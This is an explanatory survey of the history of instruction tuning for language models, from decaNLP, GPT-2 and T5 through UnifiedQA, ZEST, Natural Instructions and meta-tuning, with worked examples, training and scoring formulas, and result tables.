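# Instruction Tuning from Multitask Prompting to InstructGPT, 2018 to 2022

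## What instruction tuning is

Instruction tuning trains a language model so that people can give it a task in plain words. Researchers take a model that can already predict text, write many different tasks as instructions with correct answers, and train the model on the whole mixture. They hope the model will also follow instructions for tasks outside the mixture. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, defined it as "finetuning language models on a collection of datasets described via instructions". They built their model, FLAN, at Google. T0, from the open research project BigScience, followed in October 2021, and OpenAI's InstructGPT in early 2022.

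### Base models and prompts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is a base model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

A base model continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt, but doesn't necessarily do what the prompt requests. When Wei and colleagues asked their base model, LaMDA-PT, to translate "The dog runs." into French, it produced "The dog runs after the cat", which is a reasonable continuation of the text but not a translation.

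So people who use base models learn to dress a task up as text that has an obvious next word. Natural language inference (NLI) is a good task to try this on, and it comes up often in the history of instruction tuning. An NLI example consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the job is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Take this pair:

- Premise: Maria sold her car on Monday.
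- Hypothesis: Maria once owned a car.

The answer is yes, which is called "entailment". The hypothesis "Maria bought a bicycle" would be "neutral", because the premise neither confirms it nor rules it out, and "Maria has never owned a car" would be a "contradiction".

For GPT-3, one would write the premise, then "question: Maria once owned a car. true, false, or neither? answer:", and let the model fill in the next word. This is a zero-shot prompt because it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved examples before the new one. The model's parameters don't change in either case; the solved examples are just part of the text it continues. GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on NLI and reading comprehension. Wei and colleagues suggested that a prompt without examples may look too unlike the model's training text.

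### Fine-tuning on one task, and on many

The older remedy is fine-tuning, further training of a base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For NLI, the researcher collects many sentence pairs with known answers and trains the model until it sorts new pairs correctly. This works well, but the resulting model is specialized for that one task. Bosma and Wei (2021) pointed out in *Introducing FLAN* that each task needs many training examples and its own stored copy of the model's weights (another word for parameters), which is not always practical for very large models.

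Instruction tuning is a form of multitask fine-tuning, in which one model trains on a mixture of labelled tasks. Every task in the mixture comes with a description in ordinary language, and researchers judge the model by its performance on tasks that were not in the mixture. Users of an untuned model have to adapt it to a task through the prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Instruction tuning adjusts the parameters beforehand so that users can state their requests plainly, though they can still include solved examples in the prompt.

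Writing a large training set from scratch would be expensive, so FLAN and T0 were trained on existing datasets converted with prompt templates. A prompt template is a sentence with blanks that turns a dataset's raw example into an input text and a target text. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021), the paper on T0, gives the NLI template "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The raw example stores its answer as a number: 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral, 2 for contradiction. A second template turns those numbers into "yes", "maybe" and "no". Filling in the blanks with the Maria pair produces a question with an answer, and the same template works for every row in the dataset.

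### One pair of sentences in five formats

The Maria pair can reach a model in quite different forms.

| Format | What the model receives | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | The two sentences, in two separate fields | 0 |
| T5-style prefix | mnli premise: Maria sold her car on Monday. hypothesis: Maria once owned a car. | entailment |
| FLAN-style instruction | Maria sold her car on Monday. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Maria once owned a car."? Options: yes; it's impossible to say; no | yes |
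| T0-style question | Suppose Maria sold her car on Monday. Can we infer that "Maria once owned a car."? Yes, no, or maybe? | Yes |
| A user's free request | Maria told me she sold her car on Monday. So she did have one at some point, right? | No fixed text. For instance: "Yes, she must have had a car in order to sell it." |

With the class label, the input doesn't describe the task, and only the researcher's code records that 0 means "entailment". The prefix comes from T5, a Google model that uses text as both input and output for every task, and "mnli" is the short name of an NLI dataset. Wei and colleagues described such prefixes as mostly a tag for the dataset. A tag doesn't help with a new task, because a model that has never trained on it can't tell what it stands for.

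The FLAN and T0 versions state the task in English. A base model has seen words like "conclude" and "infer" many times before tuning, so it has at least some information to use when the task is new. It is uncertain whether this is why instructions help. Webson and colleagues noted that other researchers had questioned how much the meaning of a prompt matters. They did not take a side, and claimed only that prompts are a natural format for multitask training and that the training works.

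The free request is different again. The user doesn't mention premises or hypotheses and offers no list of answers, and several replies would do equally well. No existing dataset supplies the target text, so somebody has to write it. An answer that a person writes to show the model what to produce is a demonstration, and the first stage of InstructGPT's training relied on these. (A later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used people's rankings of the model's outputs.)

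### The training objective

For all the variety in the inputs, the quantity that training minimises is an old one. Call the whole input text x, instruction included, and call the tokens of the target text y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. The loss for one example is

loss = − [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives to a token after everything that precedes it. This is ordinary next-token prediction, counted only over the target. If the target for the Maria pair is the single token "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms). Training nudges the parameters so that the probability rises; at 0.9 the loss is down to about 0.1. A translation or a summary has more tokens and so more terms in the sum, but nothing else changes. The training run draws examples from all the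 datasets in the mixture, and one set of parameters has to serve them all. No term in the formula rewards "following instructions" as such. If that ability appears, it does so because the instruction is useful for predicting the target.

The formula fits both model designs in this history. GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT are decoder-only models. A single stack of layers processes the prompt and the answer as one sequence, from left to right, and the computation at each token can use only the tokens before it. T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the whole input at once, so the computation at each token can use the tokens on both sides, and a separate decoder then uses the encoder's result to produce the output token by token. Webson and colleagues, who built T0 on a version of T5, trained it to produce the target and never the input. An encoder-decoder model already handles these two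 texts separately, but a decoder-only model puts them in one sequence, so the training code has to leave the input tokens out of the sum.

### What counts as a new task

Everything now depends on what "tasks outside the mixture" means, and researchers can hold data back from training at different levels.

Suppose the Maria pair comes from an NLI dataset, and the model trains on the rest of that dataset. The pair is then a held-out example. A correct answer shows that the model can handle new examples of a task it trained on, as any model fine-tuned on a single task does.

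Now suppose the model has trained on several other NLI datasets but on no pair from that one. The dataset is then held out, which makes the test harder because the sentences may come from another source and the wording may differ. But the model has already trained on many thousands of examples of deciding whether one sentence implies another, so it could answer correctly while making almost no use of the instruction. Bosma and Wei had this worry about question answering, where training on one dataset might help with another and skew the results.

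For NLI to be a held-out task, the tuning data must contain no NLI datasets. The model then has to rely on the wording of the prompt, what it learned as a base model, and a general habit of answering that it picked up from other tasks. This is the only one of these tests that bears on whether a model can follow a new instruction. Wei and colleagues adopted this rule by sorting their datasets into clusters by type of task and counting a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included nothing from any of its clusters. Webson and colleagues also held out NLI, partly because most people find it intuitive to sort sentence pairs into entailments and contradictions, though hardly anyone has been taught to do it.

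A later paper, *OPT-IML* (2022), suggests that the levels measure different things. Adding more training tasks improved performance most on fully held-out and partially supervised tasks, while performance on fully supervised tasks did not change.

The rule is only as good as the sorting of datasets into tasks, though, and that involves judgment. Two sentences that mean the same thing imply each other, so Wei and colleagues removed the paraphrase datasets from the tuning whenever they tested on NLI. Webson and colleagues kept them in, arguing that a paraphrase requires implication in both directions, whereas NLI requires it in only one. In the Maria pair, for example, selling a car implies having owned one, but not the reverse. One member of the team also went through two NLI datasets by hand and found almost no entailments that would pass as paraphrases. Their defence seems fair, though they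 also held out the task of choosing the best continuation of a passage because they thought it was possibly too close to NLI. They conceded that some question-answering datasets may contain what amount to NLI questions, and that checking every dataset for them was impractical.

A held-out task is excluded from instruction tuning, but the model may still have encountered it in earlier training, however the tasks are sorted. Many web pages list trivia questions with their answers, and Webson and colleagues observed that a base model trained on such pages has in effect been trained directly to answer questions from memory.

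### How a model's answer becomes a score

Many of the datasets behind FLAN and T0 have a short list of permitted answers, but a language model can produce any text. It might answer the Maria question with "Certainly", which is not on the list. A common solution is rank classification, in which the evaluator computes the model's probability for each permitted answer and counts the most probable one as the prediction, regardless of what the model would have generated. If "yes" gets 0.06, "maybe" 0.03 and "no" 0.01, the prediction is "yes", even though other responses have a total probability of 0.90.

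This makes scoring easy, and guessing has a known accuracy of one third with three equally likely answers and one half with two. But Wei and colleagues pointed out that a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying the same thing. If it gives 0.04 to "yes", 0.05 to "certainly", 0.05 to "of course" and 0.045 to "maybe", most of that probability favours entailment, yet "maybe" scores higher than "yes" and the model gets the question wrong. They therefore added the list of options to the end of the prompt, as in the FLAN row of the table, so that the permitted wording is part of the text the model continues.

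An answer's length also affects its log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens. Each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a long option such as "it's impossible to say" can be at a disadvantage against a plain "no". For simplicity, Webson and colleagues did not correct for length.

Rank classification also can't score the free request in the last row of the table, because there are no options to rank. A high NLI score by this method shows that a model prefers the right answer among those offered, not that it would write a helpful reply to someone asking about Maria's car. This difference matters when comparing FLAN and T0 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI judged largely by whether people preferred its outputs.

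### Two questions about the history

Fine-tuning, multitask training and prompts were all in use before FLAN. Bosma and Wei said that FLAN was not the first model to train on instructions, and claimed only that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply the technique at scale. Webson and colleagues called FLAN concurrent work that used largely the same method. What was new at each step between the text-format models of 2018 and InstructGPT in early 2022, and how long did each step take?

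## Turning many language tasks into text, 2018 to 2020

Most parts of instruction tuning were in use before 2021, but in separate systems. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers trained single models on many labelled tasks, wrote task descriptions in plain English, and tested models on tasks given only a description. The first of these systems came from Salesforce in June 2018, more than three years before FLAN.

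### Ten tasks as questions

In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) took ten public datasets, one per task, and rewrote every example as a question, a context and an answer. The tasks in this benchmark, called decaNLP, include translation, summarization, NLI, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is favourable) and writing database queries. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context is the English text. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) gives the sentiment question as "Is this review negative or positive?" For the Maria pair, the context would be the premise, and the question would be "Hypothesis: Maria once owned a car. Entailment, neutral, or contradiction?"

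Earlier systems usually built the task into the model's design. McCann and colleagues made it part of the input instead. They expected this to let a model "generalize to completely new tasks through different but related task descriptions", which is very nearly the aim of instruction tuning.

Their network, MQAN, had no components reserved for a particular task. It wrote its answer one word at a time, and could copy a word from the question, copy one from the context, or pick one from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a word w is a blend of the three:

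p(w) = γ · p_vocabulary(w) + (1 − γ) · [ λ · p_context(w) + (1 − λ) · p_question(w) ]

The network computes new values of γ and λ, both between 0 and 1, for each word. Copying from the question matters for NLI because the question contains the three permitted labels. A version trained only on NLI that took the question as a separate input but couldn't copy from it was 34.7% accurate, hardly better than guessing. With copying, accuracy was 72.8%.

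One network trained on all ten tasks did almost as well overall as ten networks trained separately. McCann and colleagues added up the ten scores, each out of 100, and their best joint run totaled 571.7, compared with 586.1 for the separate networks. Some individual scores changed a lot, however. Joint training cut the translation score from 25.5 to 13.7 and the database-query score from 72.6 to 58.7, but it raised the score for relation extraction (finding, say, who illustrated a given book) from 15.6 to 34.7. This last gain came on new kinds of question, because the relation-extraction dataset tests only relations that are absent from its training data.

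McCann and colleagues also claimed some zero-shot ability. After training on one NLI dataset, the network got 62% right on another, where guessing would get about a third. Its sentiment training used film reviews, and it scored 82.1% on Amazon reviews and 80.8% on Yelp reviews. Both tests held out only the dataset, since the network had trained on the same kind of task. When they changed the labels in the sentiment question from "positive" and "negative" to "happy" and "angry", or to "supportive" and "unsupportive", performance fell only slightly. The network could therefore use labels it hadn't trained on, but because it had learned to copy one of two words from the question, it may have needed little more than a way to tell which word was more positive.

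They also tried the network on two tasks outside the ten, translation into Czech and picking out names in a text, but fine-tuned it on each task before testing it. It learned faster than a network starting from scratch. They didn't test whether it could do a new task from the question alone, which was the original hope.

### Tasks already present in web text

decaNLP needed a labelled dataset for each task. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, argued that a language model begins to learn such tasks with no labelled data at all, just by predicting the text of millions of web pages. Their model was OpenAI's GPT-2. A system for one task models p(output | input), and a general one has to model p(output | input, task), as Peiris puts it in a set of slides on the paper. If the task is itself a piece of text, an ordinary language model can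 do this without any change to its design.

People online often write "TL;DR:" (too long, didn't read) after a long post and then summarize it, so a model that predicts such pages well has to produce something like a summary after those letters. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the GPT-2 team gave the model a document followed by "TL;DR:" and took the continuation as its summary.

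On CoQA, a dataset of questions about passages, GPT-2 reached 55 F1, a score out of 100 for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples, but it was still far from useful. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, that 55 was by then more than 35 points behind the best system, and that GPT-2 scored only 4% on another question-answering dataset.

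### One format for many datasets

Raffel and colleagues went back to labelled data with T5, published in October 2019. They borrowed the idea of a common format from decaNLP and GPT-2, but replaced decaNLP's questions with short prefixes. For example, the input "translate English to German: That is good." has the target "Das ist gut." They also turned numerical answers into text. For a dataset that rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, they rounded the ratings to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write out the number, such as "2.6".

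The exact wording of a prefix had little effect on T5's results, and the researchers didn't try many alternatives. This is to be expected, because a model can learn what any fixed string stands for when it comes with thousands of training examples. T5's scores are therefore poor evidence that a model uses the meaning of a task description.

Training on many datasets at once raises the practical problem of how much of each to use. Some datasets are thousands of times larger than others, and a model that draws examples in plain proportion to size will hardly train on the small ones. Raffel and colleagues therefore put a cap on the sizes before working out the proportions. If dataset m has eₘ examples and the cap is K, the probability of drawing an example from it is

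rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / [ min(e₁, K) + min(e₂, K) + … + min(e_N, K) ]

Suppose a mixture contains 10 million translation pairs, 400,000 NLI pairs and 1,000 pronoun puzzles. Without a cap, 96% of the training examples would be translations and about 0.01% would be puzzles. With the cap K set to 65,536, translation and NLI would each make up 49.6% and the puzzles 0.8%, nearly 80 times their share without the cap. FLAN and T0 reused this rule.

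No single cap suited every task. With the cap K at 65,536, T5 scored 34.99 on English-to-French translation, which has a very large dataset, and 69.95 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. With K at about 2.1 million, the translation score rose to 37.22 but the SuperGLUE score fell to 65.10. On nearly all the tasks, giving every dataset an equal share worked worse than any cap.

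The joint model also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks, even though Raffel and colleagues used a different saved version of its parameters for each task. GLUE in the table is an older collection similar to SuperGLUE, and SQuAD is a question-answering dataset. All the mixtures include unlabelled text, and the model is a version of T5 with about 220 million parameters.

| How they trained the model | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English to French |
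|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text, then each task separately | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 39.82 |
| One mixture of all tasks | 81.42 | 67.30 | 79.78 | 36.30 |
| The mixture, then each task separately | 83.11 | 71.03 | 80.26 | 39.80 |
| The mixture without the test task, then that task | 81.98 | 71.68 | 79.97 | 39.79 |

The last row resembles instruction tuning in that the model trains on many tasks and is then applied to one that was not among them. But Raffel and colleagues fine-tuned the model on that new task for a further 262,144 steps and did not report how it performed before those steps. The new task could also overlap with the training tasks. GLUE and SuperGLUE both contain NLI datasets, so leaving out one collection did not remove NLI from training.

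Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*, suspected that earlier mixtures had failed to generalize because their tasks were too varied. They mixed only question-answering tasks, in four formats: questions whose answer is a phrase in the passage, questions that need a freely worded answer, multiple choice, and yes or no. They fine-tuned the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, on equal shares of eight datasets. The inputs had no prefixes, so the model had to infer from the question what kind of answer to give.

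On twelve datasets outside its training mixture, UnifiedQA averaged 60.7, while models trained on a single format averaged between 24.2 and 45.8. Much of this gap comes from the single-format models answering in the wrong format. For example, the model trained only on yes/no questions scored 0.6 on a dataset where the answer is a phrase from a news article. UnifiedQA beat the best single-format model on nine of the twelve datasets, but by only 0.2 to 6 points.

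Another experiment left out one training dataset at a time. BoolQ was the only yes/no dataset of the eight, and without it the model's score on BoolQ dropped from 90.2 to 8.3. Guessing yes or no would get about half right, so the model must usually have answered with something else. Training on the seven other question-answering datasets hadn't taught it to answer questions like "Was America the first country to have a president?" with a yes or a no. This is only one format, but it's probably the nearest thing to a held-out task in this work.

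### Prompts in place of training sets

In early 2020 Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze used prompts to make fine-tuning work with very few examples. They turned each example into a cloze, a sentence with a gap, for a model that had been through pre-training on filling gaps. The Maria pair might become:

"Maria sold her car on Monday"? ____, "Maria once owned a car".

A second rule matches each label to a word, with "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction. The model can already predict to some extent which word fits the gap, and training on the labelled examples can build on that. T0's templates have the same two parts, one for the input and one for the answer. Schick and Schütze, however, fine-tuned for one task at a time.

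Brown and colleagues used GPT-3 without fine-tuning and specified each task entirely in the prompt. They compared zero-shot prompts, one-shot prompts with a single solved example, and few-shot prompts, typically with 10 to 100 examples. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 F1 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot. The zero-shot score was 26.5 points above GPT-2's. On TriviaQA, where the model had to answer from memory, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot result beat the best earlier result from fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory.

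These gaps, of 3.5 and 6.9 points, are fairly small, perhaps because a question already makes clear what the model should do. On an especially hard NLI dataset and some reading-comprehension datasets, GPT-3 struggled even with solved examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, both zero-shot and few-shot scores rose with model size, but few-shot scores rose faster.

Besides the unfamiliar format of prompts without examples, one reason may be that a task description can be ambiguous, as Brown and colleagues pointed out. Someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what columns to include, and one example would show them. Brown and colleagues called fine-tuning GPT-3 a promising direction but left it for future work.

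### Two direct tests of following instructions

In October 2020, Efrat and Levy (2020) asked in *The Turking Test* whether a language model could do the work of a "turker", a worker on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They adapted the instructions that turkers had followed to write examples for several well-known datasets, and gave them to GPT-2. They used GPT-2 while they waited for access to GPT-3, which they had requested in June. They also gave the model some much easier tasks.

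| Task | Outputs that followed the instructions |
|---|---|
| Write three captions for an NLI example | 0.4% |
| Write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph | 0.2% |
| Write questions from the highlights of a news story | 4.2% |
| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
| List the nouns that meet a simple condition | 3.5% |
| Write the nth word of a sentence | 2.0% |
| Write the nth letter of a sentence | 1.3% |

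Efrat and Levy scored answers generously, accepting any that began validly regardless of what followed, and had revised the wording of each task to get the best results from GPT-2. Even so, GPT-2 would have done better on the nth-word task by always writing "the", which scores 6.4%. The letter task may be unfair to a model that processes text in tokens rather than letters, but that objection doesn't apply to the word task.

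GPT-2's mistakes were typical of a model that continues text. In 24% of the news outputs, it added more highlights to the list. In 19% of the caption outputs, it wrote further instructions. The news instructions ruled out "why" questions and most "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs included at least one of these. Efrat and Levy saw the ability to state such prohibitions as an advantage of instructions, since solved examples can only hint at what is not allowed. They suggested that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better, but that text alone might not be enough.

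A month later, Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) trained a model on task descriptions in *Learning from Task Descriptions*. They objected that a short prefix like T5's is often "a largely meaningless identifier", so they paid crowd workers to write questions that apply to many texts, about US presidents, dog breeds and national parks. Each question counts as a task and comes with about twenty passages and their answers. The dataset, ZEST, has 1,251 tasks, and its annotation cost about $9,000. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) illustrates the split between training and test questions with a model that might train on "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?" and then have to handle "Are there fish in this national park that live in caves?"

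Their measure is strict. Let μⱼ be the model's F1 over all the passages for task j, and let M be the number of tasks. The score at a threshold of 90 is

C@90 = (1/M) × (number of tasks with μⱼ ≥ 90)

A model that is right about most parks but wrong about several gets no credit for that question. The 11-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned on 538 tasks and some other question-answering datasets, passed 12% of the 599 test tasks. The human estimate of 42% comes from one of the researchers, who answered 55 of the tasks. Average F1 was closer, at 56 for the model and 74 for the person, so the threshold accounts for part of the model's low pass rate.

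The model passed 22% of the basic questions. For others, workers had slightly changed a basic question to alter its meaning, for instance by replacing "waterfall" with "canyon" in a question about hikes. The model had to pass both versions to get credit, and it did so for only 5% of these. In a separate check on the development data, it passed 7% of tasks when given only the question, compared with 12% when also given the passage, so some of its passes may not have depended on reading the passage.

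ZEST comes closest of any work before 2021 to the definition of instruction tuning. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a large base model on hundreds of tasks described in plain English and tested it on new ones without further training. But all the tasks are questions about a short passage on one of three subjects, and Wei and colleagues would probably have put the whole dataset in a single cluster. Weller and colleagues knew this was a narrow start. They wrote that the ideal system would read descriptions of the GLUE tasks and do them well with no additional training, which they considered "far beyond the current capabilities of today's models".

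### What no one had combined

In 2018, McCann and colleagues had varied tasks with plain-English descriptions, but no large base model to start from. Raffel and colleagues had such a model and a workable way to mix datasets, but their prefixes only identified which of its training tasks the model should do. Khashabi and colleagues kept to question answering because they thought a wider mixture would do worse. GPT-3 could take a prompt for any task, but had not been trained to follow prompts. By the end of 2020, no published work had fine-tuned a large base model on many kinds of task, each described in ordinary language, and then tested it on a kind of task left out of the fine-tuning.

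## Natural Instructions and the other papers of April 2021

Two papers of April 2021 supplied most of this combination, though with small models of 140 million and 770 million parameters. A third paper from the same month measured how well training on some tasks prepares a model for others, but did not rely on instructions. (Prompt tuning also dates from that month. It trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors put before the input in place of words.)

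### Instructions written for crowd workers

In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the instructions that researchers give crowd workers for building datasets. Efrat and Levy had given similar texts to GPT-2, but had not trained it on them. Mishra and colleagues obtained the instructions for nine datasets, most of them for question answering, from the researchers who had built them. They divided each set of instructions into its smallest steps and made each step a separate task. For QASC, a dataset of science questions, the steps include combining two facts, writing a question, and writing right and wrong answers to it.

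The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. In 16 of the tasks the model answers questions, in 13 it writes them, and in 12 it sorts texts into classes. The rest involve writing wrong answers, making small changes to a text, or picking out particular words. Many tasks are closely related. For example, 15 come from MC-TACO, a dataset about time. They cover five topics, such as how long events last, with three tasks for each topic: writing a question, answering it, and writing a wrong answer.

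The original instructions varied a lot in layout and length, so Mishra and colleagues sorted the content into the same fields for every task. Here is one MC-TACO task, with the longer fields condensed.

| Field | Purpose | Content for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the task and the skill | Writing questions about "event duration" |
| Definition | Gives the main instructions | Read a sentence and write a question about how long an event in it lasts. Brushing teeth, for example, usually takes a few minutes. |
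| Emphasis and caution | Repeats points that the original highlighted | The question may have more than one correct answer. |
| Things to avoid | Rules out unwanted answers | Don't write a question if the sentence states the answer. It should take common sense to answer. |
| Positive example | Shows a good answer and the reason | For "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired", a good question is "How long did Jack play basketball?", because it is about the duration of an event. |
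| Negative example | Shows a bad answer and the reason | For "He spent two hours on his homework", a bad question is "How long did he do his homework?", because the sentence gives the answer. |
| Prompt | A one-sentence command | Ask a question on "event duration" based on the provided sentence. |
| New input | The example to work on | Still, Preetam vows to marry Nandini if she meets him again. |
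| Target | What the model should produce | How long had they known each other? |

A negative example can also include a suggestion for fixing it, though this one doesn't. Tasks have about five positive examples and two negative ones on average.

Mishra and colleagues also corrected the instructions and cut repetition, which seems to have helped a great deal. They tested GPT-3 with the original and edited instructions on one task from each of four datasets. With the edited versions, the score rose from 5.0 to 42.6 on the MC-TACO task and from 3.7 to 51.3 on the QASC task. The edits reduced the average length from 2,500 tokens to 950. Efrat and Levy's very poor results may therefore be partly due to the length and layout of their instructions, as well as to their use of GPT-2.

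### Scores on unseen tasks

The model was the smaller version of BART, an encoder-decoder model like T5. Mishra and colleagues joined all the fields except the title into one long text, put the new input at the end, and trained BART to produce the target. They scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the output shares with the target in the same order. If the output has m words, the target has n, and the longest run of shared words (gaps allowed) has L, the usual form of the score is

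ROUGE-L = 100 × 2L / (m + n)

For the target "How long had they known each other?", the output "How long did they know each other?" scores 71. "For how many years has Preetam known Nandini?" scores only 27, although it is just as good a question. The measure works for many kinds of task, but correct answers get lower scores when their wording differs from the target.

The paper's 2022 conference version reports results for four ways of holding out tasks. GPT-3 received the same instructions but no training on the other tasks.

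| Tasks left out of BART's training | BART, no instructions | BART, full instructions | GPT-3, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks from each of six categories | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| All tasks of writing questions | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| All tasks from QASC | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Only the task of writing QASC questions | 20 | 56 | 33 |

Instructions improved BART's score in every row. The comparison favors instructions, since a model without them receives only the input and has to guess the task. In the first row, adding just the one-sentence prompt raised the score from 13 to 20, so the remaining fields account for 12 of the 19 points gained.

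Only the second row tests a held-out task in the strict sense. In the first row, BART had trained on 11 other question-writing tasks before being tested on two new ones. In the second row, it had trained on no question-writing tasks, and it scored 17 with instructions, nearly three times its score without instructions but only about half of GPT-3's.

Mishra and colleagues stressed that BART beat a model more than a thousand times its size. The second row casts doubt on this, and so does another of their results. When they removed the negative examples from the instructions, BART's score in the first row rose from 32 to 35, but GPT-3's rose from 24 to 44, putting GPT-3 ahead.

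The "GPT-3" that Mishra and colleagues used was davinci-instruct, a version OpenAI had adapted to follow instructions, rather than the base model. On one reading-comprehension task from Natural Instructions, it scored 47, compared with 13 for ordinary GPT-3. The results therefore compare two models tuned on instructions, one by an academic team on public data and the other by OpenAI on data it had not released.

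### Which parts of the instructions helped

Mishra and colleagues retrained BART with different parts of the instructions to find out which fields it used. These are its scores on the 12 tasks from the first row above, with three of the six categories shown separately.

| What BART received with the input | Average | Classification | Writing questions | Small changes to a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
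| Nothing | 13 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| Prompt | 20 | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Prompt and definition | 30 | 50 | 35 | 36 |
| Prompt and things to avoid | 25 | 4 | 33 | 58 |
| Prompt and emphasis | 26 | 16 | 38 | 49 |
| Prompt and positive examples | 23 | 14 | 53 | 17 |
| Prompt, definition and positive examples | 33 | 56 | 51 | 37 |
| Full instructions | 32 | 52 | 46 | 35 |

The definition helped most with classification tasks. One of these is to decide whether the answer to a question is a number, a date or a span (a phrase from the passage), and nobody could guess those three labels from the passage and question alone. Positive examples helped most when the task was to write questions, probably because a model can copy the pattern of a few good questions without understanding a definition. But the examples halved the score when the task was to make small changes to a text.

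Efrat and Levy had counted written prohibitions as an advantage of instructions. Such prohibitions did help, especially on tasks that required small changes to a text, but examples of forbidden answers made results worse. The reason for the difference is unclear, though a model trained to continue patterns may have trouble treating an example as something not to copy.

Training BART on more tasks improved its performance on unseen tasks when Mishra and colleagues included instructions, but made no real difference when they didn't. This is probably the paper's best evidence that BART learned something general about using instructions, though the test covered only six unseen tasks.

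BART was still far from doing the tasks well. Copies of BART trained separately on each task averaged 66, roughly twice the score of the model given only the instructions. People given the same instructions answered more than 96% of a sample correctly.

### Classification as yes-or-no questions

In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) used only classification tasks, but from a wider range of sources. They collected 43 datasets and wrote one to three questions for each label, 441 in all. For a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, one question is "Is this news about world events?", and the answer is yes for stories with that label and no for the rest. Other questions are about whether a tweet is ironic or a sentence is ungrammatical.

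They fine-tuned a T5 with 770 million parameters on these questions and called the method meta-tuning. The input was a text and a question, with no solved examples, and the model's score for "yes" was

s = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

To decide what counted as a new task, Zhong and colleagues labelled each dataset with properties such as "emotion" or "social media" and grouped datasets with the same properties. When they tested a model on any dataset, they left its whole group out of training. For instance, a model tested on film reviews had not trained on hotel reviews, but it might have trained on recognising emotions in text, which they acknowledged was related.

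Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a random text whose answer is "yes" gets a higher s than a random text whose answer is "no". Guessing gives 50%. The meta-tuned T5 beat a UnifiedQA model of the same size by 3.3 points on average. It was more than one point better on 59.5% of the questions and more than one point worse on 28.1%. The gain is modest, but UnifiedQA was a stronger baseline than an untuned T5 because it had already been trained to answer questions, including yes-or-no ones.

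Other changes had larger effects. Going from 220 million to 770 million parameters added 6.3 points. Starting from T5 instead of random parameters added 23.8, and the randomly initialised model did no better than guessing. Zhong and colleagues concluded that a base model already has the ability to do many such tasks, and that meta-tuning trains it to use this ability when prompted. Training for 20 times as long lowered performance on new tasks by about 3 points, perhaps because the model began to memorise which question belonged to which dataset.

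The wording of a question still mattered. "Does this post support atheism?" worked much worse than "Is the post against having religious beliefs?", though both described the same label. Averaging the model's answers over several wordings improved performance by only 0.7 points.

Zhong and colleagues predicted that meta-tuning would work better on larger models, and suspected that tests of GPT-3 had underestimated its abilities because it had not been trained this way. They also warned that companies selling access to language models might start collecting users' prompts as training data. OpenAI used its customers' prompts to train InstructGPT.

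### Transfer without instructions

In *CrossFit*, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) tested whether training on many tasks helps a model learn a new one from a few examples. They gathered 160 tasks from public datasets and, like Mishra and colleagues, used the smaller BART. They trained it first on a set of tasks and then on a small sample from the new task, with 16 examples per class for classification and 32 in total for most other tasks. Because BART's parameters changed for each new task, *CrossFit* is a study of how to improve fine-tuning, and its results can't show whether a model would do a task from a description alone.

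Because the tasks use different measures, Ye and colleagues reported average relative gain. If bⱼ is the score on task j after fine-tuning on the small sample alone, aⱼ is the score when training on other tasks comes first, and N is the number of test tasks, then

ARG = (1/N) × [ (a₁ − b₁)/b₁ + … + (a_N − b_N)/b_N ]

A rise from 50 to 70 on one task (40%) and a fall from 40 to 30 on another (25%) average out to a gain of 7.5%. Because these changes are relative, a small improvement on a very low score can raise the average a lot.

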